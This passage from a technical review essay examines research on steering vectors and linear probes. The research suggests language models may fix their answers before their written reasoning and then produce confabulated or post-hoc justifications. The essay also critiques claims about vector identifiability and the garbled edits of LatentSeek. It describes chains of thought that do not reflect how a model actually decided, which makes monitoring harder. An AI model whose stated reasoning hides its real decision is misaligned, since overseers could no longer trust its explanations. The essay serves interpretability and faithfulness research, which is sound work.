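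The control flips many answers too, and its flip rate generally levels off at about 50 per cent. Cox and colleagues had expected something like this. A model that can no longer process the question has to guess, and on a balanced yes-or-no task, half of guesses differ from the original answer. If a push makes the model guess in a share g of cases, the flip rate is g/2, which cannot exceed one half. A higher rate requires an effect that favours the opposite answer.

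The probe vector beat the control for all five models on every task. The gap was widest for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly because random pushes affected these larger models less.

A steering vector can fail this test. *CogBias* (2026) learned eight directions meant to reduce cognitive biases, four in a Llama model and four in a Qwen model, and compared each with orthogonal vectors. None did significantly better than the orthogonal vectors. Any large enough push lowered the bias scores, so the lower scores were not evidence that the learned directions had a special role in producing the bias.

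Esakkiraja and colleagues used a different control in their work on tool calls. They steered with a vector for another yes-or-no decision, the difference between true and false on a set of logic questions, at settings where the activations were of similar size. This vector flipped no tool decisions, so not every meaningful yes-or-no direction will flip them.

Beating the control shows that the direction matters, but not what it stands for. A vector that made a model say "yes" to everything would flip every answer in the "no" group, far above the 50 per cent that guessing can produce, without revealing how the model decides. Cox and colleagues therefore examine the text the models wrote before the flipped answers.

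### Four kinds of reasoning

They sort each flipped answer by two questions. Are all the stated premises true, and does the conclusion follow from them? For the sentence "Lionel Messi shot a free throw", which is implausible because Messi plays football, the four combinations could look like this:

| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | Sound reasoning: Messi is a footballer and free throws belong to basketball, so the sentence is implausible. | Non-entailment: Messi is a footballer and free throws belong to basketball, so the sentence is plausible. |
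| Some premise false | Confabulation: Messi is a basketball player and free throws belong to basketball, so the sentence is plausible. | Hallucination: Messi is a tennis player and free throws belong to basketball, so the sentence is plausible. |

The flipped answers are all wrong, so none of them should involve sound reasoning. When the steered model called Messi a basketball player, it was confabulating.

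Real outputs are often less tidy. In a non-entailment case, Gemma 2 2B correctly repeats that limes are the cheapest fruit, then rejects the statement that limes are the cheapest. In a confabulation, Qwen 2.5 1.5B is given the statement that Mel finished a golf tournament above Ada, writes that this "means Ada finished above Mel", and answers that Ada came first. In a hallucination, Qwen 2.5 3B generates a muddled defence of wishing to be disabled that includes the non-word "choyevness".

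GPT-5-mini sorted the cases. To check its consistency, Cox and colleagues had it label 200 randomly chosen cases a second time. The first pass found 108 hallucinations, 47 confabulations, 40 non-entailments and 5 cases of sound reasoning. The second pass gave the same label in 163 cases and changed 37, 24 of them to hallucination. More than half of the sample was therefore labelled hallucination, which is the kind of text one would expect from a model that is no longer reasoning coherently.

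The share of hallucinations tends to rise with steering strength, and it is consistently highest on logical deduction. An early, informal write-up of the project covered only Gemma 2 9B and sorted its sports answers at strength 8. Of 69 responses, 34 were non-entailments and 31 were confabulations, so at most four were hallucinations. With a capable enough model and moderate steering, the two patterns that interest Cox and colleagues seem to account for nearly all responses.

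They label only steered answers that flipped, so they can't compare the rate of confabulation in those answers with the rate among ordinary mistakes. This matters most for the weakest models. Qwen 2.5 1.5B gets about a third of the logic questions wrong without steering, and the golf example comes from a push of strength 2, the smallest in the sweep, so the model might have made the same mistake without it.

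### Collapse, or changed premises

Cox and colleagues consider two other explanations for the flips. One is that strong steering damages the model's reasoning in general. They cite the control and the confabulations as evidence against this. To write a confabulation, a model has to choose a false premise that makes the wrong conclusion look justified and introduce it early enough to use it. A model whose reasoning had collapsed should not be able to do that.

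The early write-up points out that pushes towards "no" could succeed by making the model generally sceptical, because almost any denial will make a sentence about sport seem implausible. A push towards "yes" is harder, because the athlete and the action must end up in the same sport. The steered model did this for several sports. For instance, its text described a bicycle kick as a common way to score in basketball, which made it plausible that a basketball player had scored one.

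This argument holds for the confabulations but not for the hallucinations, the largest group in the sample of 200. Many answers at high steering strengths were also unparseable, and Cox and colleagues drop any setting with fewer than 20 parseable answers, so the flip rates there appear to describe only the outputs that could be parsed. Collapse probably explains much of what happens at the upper end of each sweep and very little at the lower end.

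The other explanation is that the vector changes what the model writes, and the model then bases its answer on that text. In that case the probe would have found something that shapes the reasoning, and the answer would follow from that reasoning. Cox and colleagues reply by pointing to the non-entailments, in which the written premises stay true and still support the original answer, yet the answer changes. In these cases the edit must have changed the answer by some route other than the written argument.

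But Cox and colleagues added the vector at every position after the prompt, including the one where the model writes its answer. If the edit left the reasoning alone and pushed directly on that last choice, we would also expect reasoning that does not entail the answer. Because they shuffle which option is A and which is B, such a push would have to favour "yes" or "no" rather than a letter, and leave the model to find the matching letter. They acknowledge the problem and say that resolving it would require stopping the steering before the answer phrase, which they leave to future work.

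*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports a similar comparison for a different kind of steering, which pushes models towards emotions such as fear, and measures how their choices between risky options change. On several tasks, steering only the tokens of the deliberation had broadly similar effects to steering the answer as well. So steering can change a choice without being applied to the answer token. But this also suggests that much of the effect comes through the written deliberation, which is the explanation Cox and colleagues argued against.

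The confabulations also fit that explanation. If steering leads a model to write that Messi plays basketball, the answer "plausible" follows from that text in the ordinary way and doesn't require an earlier decision. The early write-up discusses a version of this explanation in which the edit corrupts the model's beliefs and the model then reasons honestly from them. It describes this as unlikely, because random changes of belief would rarely match the answer the researchers wanted.

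An informal experiment posted on an internet forum suggests that false beliefs can produce the same kind of text. The poster worked with Gemma 3 1B and, instead of adding a fixed vector, passed each hidden state through a fitted linear map:

h′ = Wh + b

The poster fitted W and b to pairs of statements such as "The Moon is made of rock" and "The Moon is made of cheese". When the map followed these pairs too closely, the model switched between rock and cheese in the same sentence. With a heavily smoothed map, it answered "Is the Moon made of cheese?" with "a resounding *yes*" and gave a fluent but repetitive account of ancient Greek astronomers and cheese-like lunar dust. This is weak evidence because it is a single printed output from a very small model, without counts or a control. But the model produced a justification even though the map was fitted to altered facts, not to the model's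 own early answers. Confabulated reasoning alone therefore doesn't show that a model had chosen its answer in advance.

### What the vector stands for

The vector may encode something closer to an impression of the question than "my answer is yes". Cox and colleagues apply the output head to it and list the highest-scoring tokens. The lists include "impossible" for anachronisms, "inappropriate" and "unacceptable" for social acceptability, and "incompatible" for sports. Many other tokens, such as "fflush" and "weblog", have no obvious connection to the task, even after the authors filter for alphabetical tokens.

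Cox and colleagues conclude that the probe picks up general concepts like implausibility, which determine the answer when combined with a particular question. They think it reasonable to call such a concept the pre-committed answer. That stretches the word "answer" somewhat. A first impression that a sentence sounds odd is weaker than a verdict, and a person can have that impression and still think the matter through. Many different vectors can also produce the same outputs, so the success of this one does not prove that the model itself uses it. In the revised paper, they claim only that a meaningful direction relevant to the answer exists before the reasoning and has a causal effect, and they remain agnostic about whether steering edits a pre-commitment mechanism.

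*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs* reports a related result for multiple-choice questions. It finds a "correctness direction" in models from three families, in the last few tokens of each answer option and the delimiter after it. Steering along this direction towards an option makes the models confabulate reasoning in favour of it. Here the early signal does concern an answer, since the models seem to mark each option as right or wrong while still reading the question. The effect is weaker for mathematics that needs step-by-step working, which is consistent with what Cox and colleagues think about logical deduction.

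### Reasoning models

All five models in the main experiments were trained to follow instructions. Reasoning models go through further reinforcement learning that rewards right answers at the end of long chains of thought. Cox and colleagues tried one, GPT-OSS 20B, and the method mostly failed. The probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms and was considerably lower than in the other models on the remaining tasks. Steering flipped hardly more answers than the control did, even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suspect that reasoning models depend more on the tokens of the chain of thought and less on the early signal.

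Liu and Sreedhar, in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, found the same split between reading and steering when they compared two models with the same architecture, Llama 3.1 8B and a version of it trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The questions tempt people into well-known errors, such as ignoring base rates. In the ordinary model, steering along a probe direction from before the answer moved the rate of tempting wrong answers smoothly between 31 and 69 per cent. In the reasoning version, the rate moved by at most 5 points and in no consistent direction, although a probe could still read the distinction from its hidden states. Liu and Sreedhar caution that they didn't rescale the push for the second model, so a better calibrated one might work.

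Steering strength may partly explain why Esakkiraja and colleagues succeeded where these two attempts failed. They used strengths of up to 12, and up to 30 in one setting where the activations were much larger. Before the first reasoning token, a probe predicted the tool decisions of both their models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, with an AUC above 0.9 on both benchmarks. This early prediction matched the probe's prediction at the end of the reasoning in over 80 per cent of cases, so a substantial minority of decisions may still have changed during the reasoning.

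Qwen3-4B was harder to steer when it ran without a reasoning phase. On one benchmark, at strength 12, a push towards calling a tool flipped 62 per cent of decisions with reasoning and 29 per cent without. A push away from calling one flipped 49 per cent with reasoning and 18 per cent without. The higher rates with reasoning suggest that the push accumulates in the reasoning, token by token. If the edit only overwrote a finished decision, a reasoning phase should make little difference or should give the model a chance to recover.

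The direction of the push also affected what the model wrote. Two other language models compared each steered response with the original. When Qwen3-4B flipped towards calling a tool on that benchmark, the judges agreed on a category in 58 cases, and in 53 of them it was invented support. Asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, the steered model justified setting the volume to 100. The judges found no invented support in the 27 flips away from a tool on which they agreed. Unlike using the wrong tool, declining to use the right one doesn't require a made-up reason, because a small doubt is enough. The reasoning in these flips mostly became longer and more hesitant. In one case, the model questioned whether "Pleasanton" needed a state and ended by asking the user for more details.

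*Why2Speak* (2026) examines when a model's answer becomes fixed, without editing the hidden states. It trains a model to decide whether to intervene in a conversation. With reasoning switched off, a probe at the end of the prompt predicts the decision almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for a prediction from the text alone. With reasoning switched on, a probe at the same position predicts the decision little better than the text alone does, and the decision seems to form during the chain of thought. So whether a model decides before it starts generating text can depend on whether reasoning is switched on.

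The difficulty of the question also matters. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, both much larger than the models that Cox and colleagues steered. On easy recall questions, a probe could read the final answer from the hidden states long before a monitor could infer it from the text. Stopping as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80 per cent of the tokens at similar accuracy. On hard, multi-step science questions, it saved at most 30 per cent. The models backtracked almost only in responses where the probe showed a large shift, so the backtracking was probably not merely performative.

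These results suggest that reasoning models often commit to an answer or action partway through their reasoning. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, report that models move sharply from passing guesses to a stable answer, often within a single step. Later steps leave the answer's probability unchanged, and cutting them shortens the reasoning by up to 55 per cent with little loss of accuracy. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) stops agents at many points in their reasoning and forces them to act. Their preferred action changes six times on average and settles at a median of 49 per cent of the way through. Any explicit commitment in the text almost always comes after that point, by a median of 523 tokens.

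In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, however, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues found that, on commonsense and analytical questions, reasoning models often use the chain of thought post hoc, as instruction-tuned models do. Only models trained on the outputs of a reasoning model relied heavily on the chain of thought.

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, gives an example in which a long chain of thought rarely corrects a wrong first answer. The question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away, and the right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses, and switching on its reasoning mode helped in only about 5 per cent of cases. Jo then used an activation oracle to read the hidden states just before the recommendation. The oracle's output was "walk" for 15 of 22 responses, compared with 17 per cent of readings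 from unrelated text. Six of the 22 responses went on to recommend driving, and the oracle's output was "walk" for five of those. The sample is tiny, but in these cases the model seems to have leaned towards the wrong answer until shortly before it gave the right one.

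## The view that steering controls a model without explaining it

Cox and colleagues infer a fact about the model from a successful edit. People who hold the third view accept that steering works but reject this kind of inference, because a vector can produce the right behaviour even if it isn't the one the model itself uses.

Venkatesh and Kurapath make the most general case for this view in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. They call a steering vector identifiable if no other vector, apart from rescaled copies, would give the same outputs on every prompt at every strength. They argue that steering vectors are not identifiable, even for a researcher who can read and edit all the hidden states at one layer.

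### The null-space argument

The argument starts from a linear approximation. If o(h) is the list of token scores that follow from a hidden state h, a small push changes the scores roughly in proportion:

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

The matrix J, called the Jacobian, has one row for every token in the vocabulary and one column for every entry of the hidden state. Each number in it is the rate at which one token's score changes with one entry. Now suppose that some non-zero vector v₀ has no effect on any score, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then for any number β,

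J(v + βv₀) = Jv + βJv₀ = Jv

Each value of β gives a different steering vector with the same effect, so there are infinitely many such vectors. The vectors v₀ that satisfy Jv₀ = 0 make up the null space of J. If the hidden state has d entries and J has rank r, meaning that the scores respond to r independent directions, the null space has d − r dimensions.

If the hidden states in the earlier two-token example have a third entry that the output head ignores, the head's row for token A becomes (1, 0, 0) and its row for B becomes (0, 1, 0). Adding (−1, 1, 0) to the state (2, 1, 0) gives B a probability of 0.73, as before. Adding (−1, 1, 5) or (−1, 1, −5) gives exactly the same probability, although these two vectors point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.85. Because no experiment on the outputs can distinguish them, a researcher who found (−1, 1, 5) and wrongly concluded that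 the third entry stands for B could not discover the error from the model's behaviour.

### Whether the null space exists

The toy model must have a null space because its hidden states have three entries and its vocabulary has only two tokens. A language model has more tokens than entries, and Venkatesh and Kurapath give typical figures of 50,000 tokens and 2,000 to 8,000 entries. J can then have rank d, the number of entries, in which case only the zero vector satisfies Jv₀ = 0. They acknowledge that d is the theoretical maximum but argue that the rank is far lower in practice.

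Their evidence for this comes from a different matrix. They recorded hidden states on 200 prompts at three depths, computed the covariance of those states, and counted the singular values above 0.01. They found 57 to 63 in Llama 3.1 8B, whose hidden states have 4,096 entries, and 116 to 139 in Qwen2.5-3B, which has 2,048. From this they conclude that 86 to 94 per cent of the space is inert. (Their own formula gives 98.6 per cent for the Llama layer where they print 94.3.)

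But the covariance only shows where hidden states vary, so it can miss directions that J shows the outputs respond to. A hidden-state entry that equals 3 on every prompt has no variance, yet the output head might multiply it by 100. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove a related point about an average Jacobian from a middle layer to the last hidden state. The directions it identifies as influential can account for arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance in the hidden states.

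The sample was also small. If Venkatesh and Kurapath recorded one state per prompt, as their definition of the hidden state suggests, their 200 states can vary in at most 199 directions. The sample would then have shown no variation in at least 95 per cent of Llama's dimensions, even if the model used them. They acknowledge as a limitation that they did not check whether the two null spaces coincide.

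Few studies have tried to measure the Jacobian itself, and their results disagree. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) study the same J averaged over general text. They estimate that the outputs of Gemma 2 2B respond to about 1,990 of the 2,304 dimensions at layer 12, which would leave a very small null space. However, they extrapolated this number from counts of influential features, and its 95 per cent interval, 545 to 5,130, extends well past the 2,304 dimensions available. They treat the number as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

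By contrast, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the effective dimension of linear maps computed for one input at a time falls steadily from layer to layer in Llama and other models. However, these maps run from the input to a layer rather than from a layer to the scores. A low effective dimension also means only that a few directions dominate, and the others can still have an effect.

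Both results could be right, because J changes with the prompt. Ostrow and colleagues show that in four open models the average Jacobian can look quite unlike the Jacobians for single prompts, so a direction that has no effect on one prompt may well matter on another. Venkatesh and Kurapath define a direction as undetectable only if it is null on every prompt. They assume, without testing it, that the weights fix the null space and all prompts share it, so they think more prompts would not help to rule out directions. A large exact null space therefore looks doubtful, but many directions plausibly have only a weak effect on any given prompt.

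### What the experiments compared

Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested their claim by steering the two models at their middle layers. For each of five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness), they computed a steering vector v as a difference of means over 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They then drew random vectors v⊥ perpendicular to v and steered 100 new prompts with v and with v + v⊥. Trained classifiers scored the outputs for the trait. The researchers compared the two sets of scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. With 100 prompts, chance alone could produce values nearly this large.

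However, the added vectors had length 1, and Venkatesh and Kurapath don't report the length of v. If v has length 10, adding a vector of length 1 at right angles turns it by about 6 degrees and lengthens it by about 0.5%. The original and changed vectors would then be nearly identical, and should produce nearly identical text whether or not J has a null space.

The results are also less uniform than these averages suggest. In a larger test with 50 random vectors per trait, again of length 1, the average d exceeded 0.2 for three of the ten combinations of trait and model. In a test across different kinds of prompt, it reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute these higher values to the classifiers' high variance on those traits. But d has the standard deviation in its denominator, so noisier scores should make it smaller.

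In an appendix, they did match the length of v⊥ to that of v, and they measured the distance between lists of next-token scores instead of using classifiers. The table shows how far v moved the scores from their unsteered values, and how much further adding v⊥ moved them.

| Trait | Qwen, steering with v | Qwen, adding v⊥ | Llama, steering with v | Llama, adding v⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 119.1 | 64.4 |
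| Sentiment | 67.6 | 62.8 | 87.7 | 61.8 |
| Truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 206.0 | 121.3 |
| Politeness | 53.1 | 53.0 | 116.9 | 98.7 |
| Agreeableness | 75.7 | 64.6 | 120.0 | 85.0 |

A vector in the null space would not have changed the scores. In Qwen, the random vector changed them about as much as the steering vector did.

Venkatesh and Kurapath focus on a ratio instead:

R = ‖o(v) − o(v + v⊥)‖ / ‖o(v) − o(v_rand)‖

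The denominator compares v with a random vector of the same length used in its place. R was between 0.67 and 0.73 for Qwen and between 0.47 and 0.68 for Llama. The paper takes values below 1 as a sign that orthogonal additions disturb the model less than random directions do, but simple geometry predicts such values. If v has length L, the two edits in the numerator differ by a vector of length L. The two in the denominator differ by v − v_rand, whose length is about √2 L, because random vectors in a space this large are nearly at right angles to v. If J had no null space and responded equally to every direction, R would be 1/√2, or about 0.71, which is close to the values for Qwen. The ratio is lower for Llama because v moves that model's scores more than a random direction does.

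So the outputs were not identical, and the classifier results support only a weaker claim, that many token scores can change while the trait stays the same. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest this might happen because v is like a steady north wind, while the random part is like turbulence, which may carry as much energy but has no consistent direction. This is reasonable, but they report classifier scores only for the added vectors of length 1.

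Their other main test compares v with the first principal component of the hidden states for the same 50 pairs, which is the direction in which those states vary most. The cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet d never exceeded 0.26, which at first sight is the paper's most striking result. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine was −0.54 and d was 0.19.

The similar scores would mean much more if both vectors had been shown to change the trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath give no unsteered trait scores for this comparison, and two vectors that leave the trait unchanged will also produce similar scores. They plot scores for v at strengths from 0 to 3, but report only that the curves for v and v + v⊥ overlap, not how much either rises. The direction of greatest variance may be unrelated to the trait. Its sign is also arbitrary, so the same method could just as easily have returned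 the opposite vector, with a cosine of +0.54.

### Adding a random vector and substituting one

These results are consistent with the orthogonal control in the previous section, where a random vector of the same length flipped far fewer answers than the probe vector. Cox and colleagues replaced the steering vector with a random vector, while Venkatesh and Kurapath added a random vector to the steering vector. In the linear approximation, the first edit changes the scores by αJr and the second by αJv + αJr, which still includes the whole effect of v.

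In the original two-token example, adding the control r = (1, 1) alone leaves A ahead. Adding v + r makes B win, with the same probability as adding v alone. A vector that beats the orthogonal control must therefore contain something that affects the output, but it may also contain a good deal that does not.

A harder test of uniqueness is to look for substitutes that have no component along the original vector. One experimenter described such a test on a small Qwen chat model in a 2024 internet forum post. The experimenter started with a vector of length 7 that made the model answer in Python code, then used gradient descent to find vectors at right angles to it, and to one another, that produced nearly the same hidden states eight layers later. Several hundred of these vectors also made the model write code.

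These vectors worked only at a length of around 20, much longer than the original. At length 7 the model gave its usual refusal. The linear argument can't explain this. If twenty vectors w each satisfy Jw = Jv, then so does their average, but the average of the first twenty also produced a refusal, and produced code only when scaled back up. The substitutes therefore seem to work only when they are too large for the linear approximation to hold, and the experimenter was unsure whether the model ever uses such directions on its own.

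In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) built steering vectors of ordinary size for 36 behaviours in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, using seven styles of training prompt for each. The vectors for a given behaviour pointed in different directions depending on the prompt style, but steered about equally well. This supports non-uniqueness better than the principal-component test does, because vectors of this kind have a measurable effect on average. However, the different vectors could still share one component that produces the entire steering effect.

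### Success through unused pathways

An edit can also succeed by triggering a computation that the model never performs on ordinary input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Makelov and colleagues, gives a small example. A network with input x has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. The first unit has no connection to the output, and the second is always zero.

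Suppose the input is 1, so the units hold (1, 0, 1). A researcher replaces the state's component along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the same component from a run with input 5, where the units hold (5, 0, 5). The state becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. The edit works, but only through the second unit, which is 0 in every normal run.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. Makelov and colleagues test for an illusion by removing the part of the direction that lies in the null space of the weights that follow, then checking whether the edit still works. Wu and colleagues apply this test to the third unit alone, which both sides agree carries the signal. With the same inputs, the output falls from 5 to 1.8, so the test wrongly labels a correct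 explanation an illusion. They argue that natural hidden states usually have some component in the null space, and that such cases reflect how networks spread information across units. They also consider the evidence from real models weak, because the edits to GPT-2's feed-forward layers changed the answer as intended in at most 4.2 per cent of cases.

Their reply shows that the test is unreliable, but an edit may still activate a silent unit. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that this can happen with the standard steering recipe. They build a small network that sorts states into classes A and B, and add the difference between the class means to both B states. Both flip to A, but one flip depends entirely on a unit that stays at zero for every natural state of either class. When they move that edited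 state back into the range of natural A states, the decision no longer flips.

Grant and colleagues distinguish shifts that the later layers ignore, which are harmless for most purposes, from shifts that activate hidden pathways. They stress that whether a shift is harmful depends on the claim being made. An engineer who only wants to change the answer has no reason to care which pathway produced the new one.

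It is hard to measure how often edits to real language models succeed for the wrong reason, because nobody knows in advance which ones do. To address this, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off shows which edits depend on them. One method they tested, distributed alignment search, learns a direction by gradient descent and copies the state along it from one input to another. When the method was used to change a pronoun from "he" to "she" or back, 81 to 100 per cent of its successful edits depended on the planted pathways, excluding one type of pathway that keeps every neuron within its normal range. On a grammar task where the model's own signal is stronger, the share was below 10 per cent in GPT-2 but as high as 76 per cent in Qwen.

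The results for unmodified models are much more reassuring. Liu and Chen reran successful edits while restricting the final-position activation of every later feed-forward neuron to its range in natural runs with the same answer. They counted an edit as dependent on unnatural activity if this restriction reduced the decision's margin by more than a typical natural margin. At most 0.2 per cent of successful mean-difference edits met this criterion.

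That is good evidence that ordinary steering vectors rarely push single neurons far out of range to get their effect, at least on simple grammatical tasks. But the check caught at most 2.6 per cent of the planted cases in which each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, compared with 80 to 94 per cent of those in which individual neurons left their range. It also ignores attention. Measuring the edited state's distance from natural states doesn't solve the problem, because on the pronoun task the edited states that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural states than those that succeeded genuinely.

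Learned and averaged directions also differ in the size of their effects. Researchers often treat a larger effect as stronger evidence that a direction carries a concept. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found that one learned direction in Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer about three times as far as copying the entire last hidden state, which contains that direction.

They prove that, to first order, the effects of orthogonal parts add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole moves the answer by 1 and one part moves it by 3, the rest must move it back by 2. The learned part had a stronger effect than the whole state because its training rewarded ever larger effects. When they trained it to match the whole state's effect instead, most of the excess disappeared. A difference of means is not optimised for larger effects, so it is less prone to this problem than a vector optimised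 to change the answer.

### How reliable the control is

This view's claim that steering controls models also needs qualifying. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) reran three published methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. The original papers had covered only a few models.

Two of the methods are meant to replace worked examples in a prompt with a vector. A function vector adds the average output of selected attention heads to a hidden state, while a task vector overwrites the hidden state with one from a prompt that contains examples. Da Silva and colleagues tested them on 11 simple tasks, such as giving antonyms, naming capitals and translating words. They counted how often a vector recovered at least 90 per cent of the same model's accuracy with five written examples. Function vectors with default settings did so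 in 20 per cent of model-task pairs, and task vectors in 35 per cent. An extensive search over layers, strengths and numbers of heads raised the figure for function vectors to 52 per cent.

Some models didn't respond to steering at any layer, and the best layer varied widely between models and tasks. Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' architecture, such as depth or number of attention heads, and found no clear pattern. But when they tested task vectors on seven larger models, each with at least 13 billion weights, the vectors worked reasonably well on all of them.

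The third method, DoLa, compares the output head's readouts at different layers to favour factual answers, so it adjusts token scores rather than hidden states. On one measure of truthfulness, it raised the original Llama 7B's score from 0.26 to 0.32, left Llama 3 8B's at 0.32, and lowered Qwen 2 72B's from 0.44 to 0.39.

Braun describes a similar problem with adding trait vectors of the kind Venkatesh and Kurapath study, which none of these three methods does. A vector that shifts a behaviour in the right direction on average can have no effect on some prompts and the opposite effect on others, and some behaviours hardly respond at all. Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose training pairs gave similar differences and for those whose positive and negative examples lay further apart along the vector. Braun argues that steering is unreliable because a single direction is often too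 simple to capture how the model represents the behaviour.

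## Whether the unreadable words contribute to the right answer

LatentSeek sometimes corrects a wrong answer while turning the opening of the solution into near-gibberish. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that models reason best in a form people can't follow. But the garbled words could also be a by-product of the editing, in which case the right answer would come from the ordinary reasoning that follows them, or just from trying the problem a second time.

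In LatentSeek, an edited state affects the rest of the solution only through the token decoded from it. If two different sets of edited states give the same opening words, greedy decoding (always taking the most likely token) produces the same solution from both. Any effect the edits have on the answer must therefore come through the garbled words.

LatentSeek passes on only tokens, which undercuts a common argument for working with hidden states, that a vector holds far more detail than a token. In Llama 3.1 8B, a hidden state has 4,096 entries of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits, while choosing one of about 128,000 tokens conveys at most 17 bits. Giving the edited opening to the same model as ordinary input would produce the same solution, without editing any hidden states. So the garbled words matter in the sense that the edit affects the answer only through them. It is still unclear whether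 these particular words help or whether almost any new opening would work as well.

### Why the openings are garbled

LatentSeek's rewards are never positive, so each update lowers the current token's score until another token with a similar score passes it, regardless of the surrounding words. In the two-token example, where the state starts at (2, 1) with gradient (0.27, −0.27), two steps of size 1 changed the readout from A to B.

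The plain rule would at least protect words to which the model gives a high probability. If the state were (5, 1), token A would have a probability of 0.98, the gradient would be only (0.018, −0.018), and the same steps would barely move the state. But LatentSeek uses the Adam optimiser, whose first step moves every entry by about the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. With a learning rate of 0.6, that step would take (2, 1) to (1.4, 1.6) and (5, 1) to (4.4, 1.6). The gap between the scores would shrink by 1.2 in both cases, so the more probable token would be protected only by its larger starting gap.

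The whole solution also receives a single reward, so an arithmetic error in the last line makes the update push every edited state away from its token, including those in a harmless phrase like "To solve this problem". Each replacement was a close competitor at its position given the original preceding words, but those words may have changed too by the time it appears.

The trains example fits this account closely. Li and colleagues print the openings of the ordinary and edited solutions, which line up word by word. Nine of the first 13 tokens differ, counting the comma as a token, and the table shows eight of these nine.

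| Preceding words in the ordinary solution | Ordinary token | Edited token |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | To | Let |
| To | solve | find |
| To solve this | problem | , |
| this problem, | we | let |
| problem, we | need | 'll |
| we need to | break | understand |
| break it down | into | step |
| it down into | steps | two |

Every edited token is a natural continuation of the words in the left-hand column: "To find", "we'll", "we need to understand", "break it down step" by step, "into two". The result is gibberish only because the method made all the substitutions at once.

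The same process would explain other oddities that Li and colleagues highlight. "Total number of downloads" becomes "total downloads of downloads" when "downloads" replaces "number". Non-words like "thecy" probably arise when "the" replaces the first half of a name such as "Marcy". The garbled text is a mixture of the model's second choices for an ordinary English sentence, so explaining it doesn't require a private language.

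Much of the text also remains understandable. After an odd first phrase, the edited solution to the downloads problem gives a sensible plan in broken English, which is to calculate the downloads for the second and third months. An opening like this could help in the same way as any readable plan.

Editing more of the solution did not consistently raise accuracy, though one might expect it to if the unreadable words contributed useful reasoning. Li and colleagues varied the edited share from 10 to 80 per cent on GSM8K. Accuracy fell steadily for Qwen2-7B, and for Qwen2.5-1.5B it peaked at a 20 per cent share and then dropped sharply. Only Qwen2.5-14B kept improving as the share rose to about 60 per cent, and the gain was small. Li and colleagues warn that too much incoherent text can make the self-score unreliable, which may account for part of the decline.

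The learning rates also cast doubt on the idea that a small adjustment is enough to produce a right answer. Most runs used a rate of 0.03 or 0.05, but Qwen2.5-1.5B used 10 for GSM8K in JSON format. At that rate, Adam's first step moves every entry of every edited state by about 10, which probably leaves little of the original state. This run produced the largest gain on GSM8K, 28.9 points, and its solutions were 3.8 times as long as the ordinary ones.

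Position-by-position replacement can't explain all the odd wording, however. *LatentEvolve* (2025) describes a related method that stores successful edits and reuses them on later problems. It prints two correct solutions with phrases such as "Need-no-regularization-scan start" and "no require regularization itself". The method optimises only 15 vectors, but the strange wording continues well beyond 15 tokens. The vectors may influence the later text directly, or the model may continue in the clipped style it began with. *LatentEvolve* interprets the wording as a sign of "machine-native" reasoning, but a reader can easily follow the argument in both examples.

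### Weak baselines and second attempts

LatentSeek's accuracy gains may come from something other than the garbled words. On GSM8K with boxed answers, LatentSeek edited at most one in 20 of Qwen2.5-14B's solutions, and accuracy rose by 0.5 points, or about six problems out of 1,319. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 1.66 updates and gained 28 points. LatentSeek thus raised accuracy most where the model's first solutions often failed the scoring, which could happen for causes unrelated to reasoning.

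Formatting is one such reason. For boxed answers on GSM8K, Li and colleagues added a formatting score for three of the five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. These three gained 28.4, 16.4 and 2.8 points, while the two models without the score gained 1.3 and 0.5.

Two other groups have rerun LatentSeek on the same pair of models. *Amortized Latent Steering* (Egbuna, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) used it as a baseline for a method that needs less computation. *GradCuit* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a successor. The GradCuit team includes LatentSeek's first author, so a badly configured rerun is less likely. The table gives GSM8K accuracy in per cent, first with an ordinary chain of thought and then with LatentSeek. "Free text" is the prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning without JSON.

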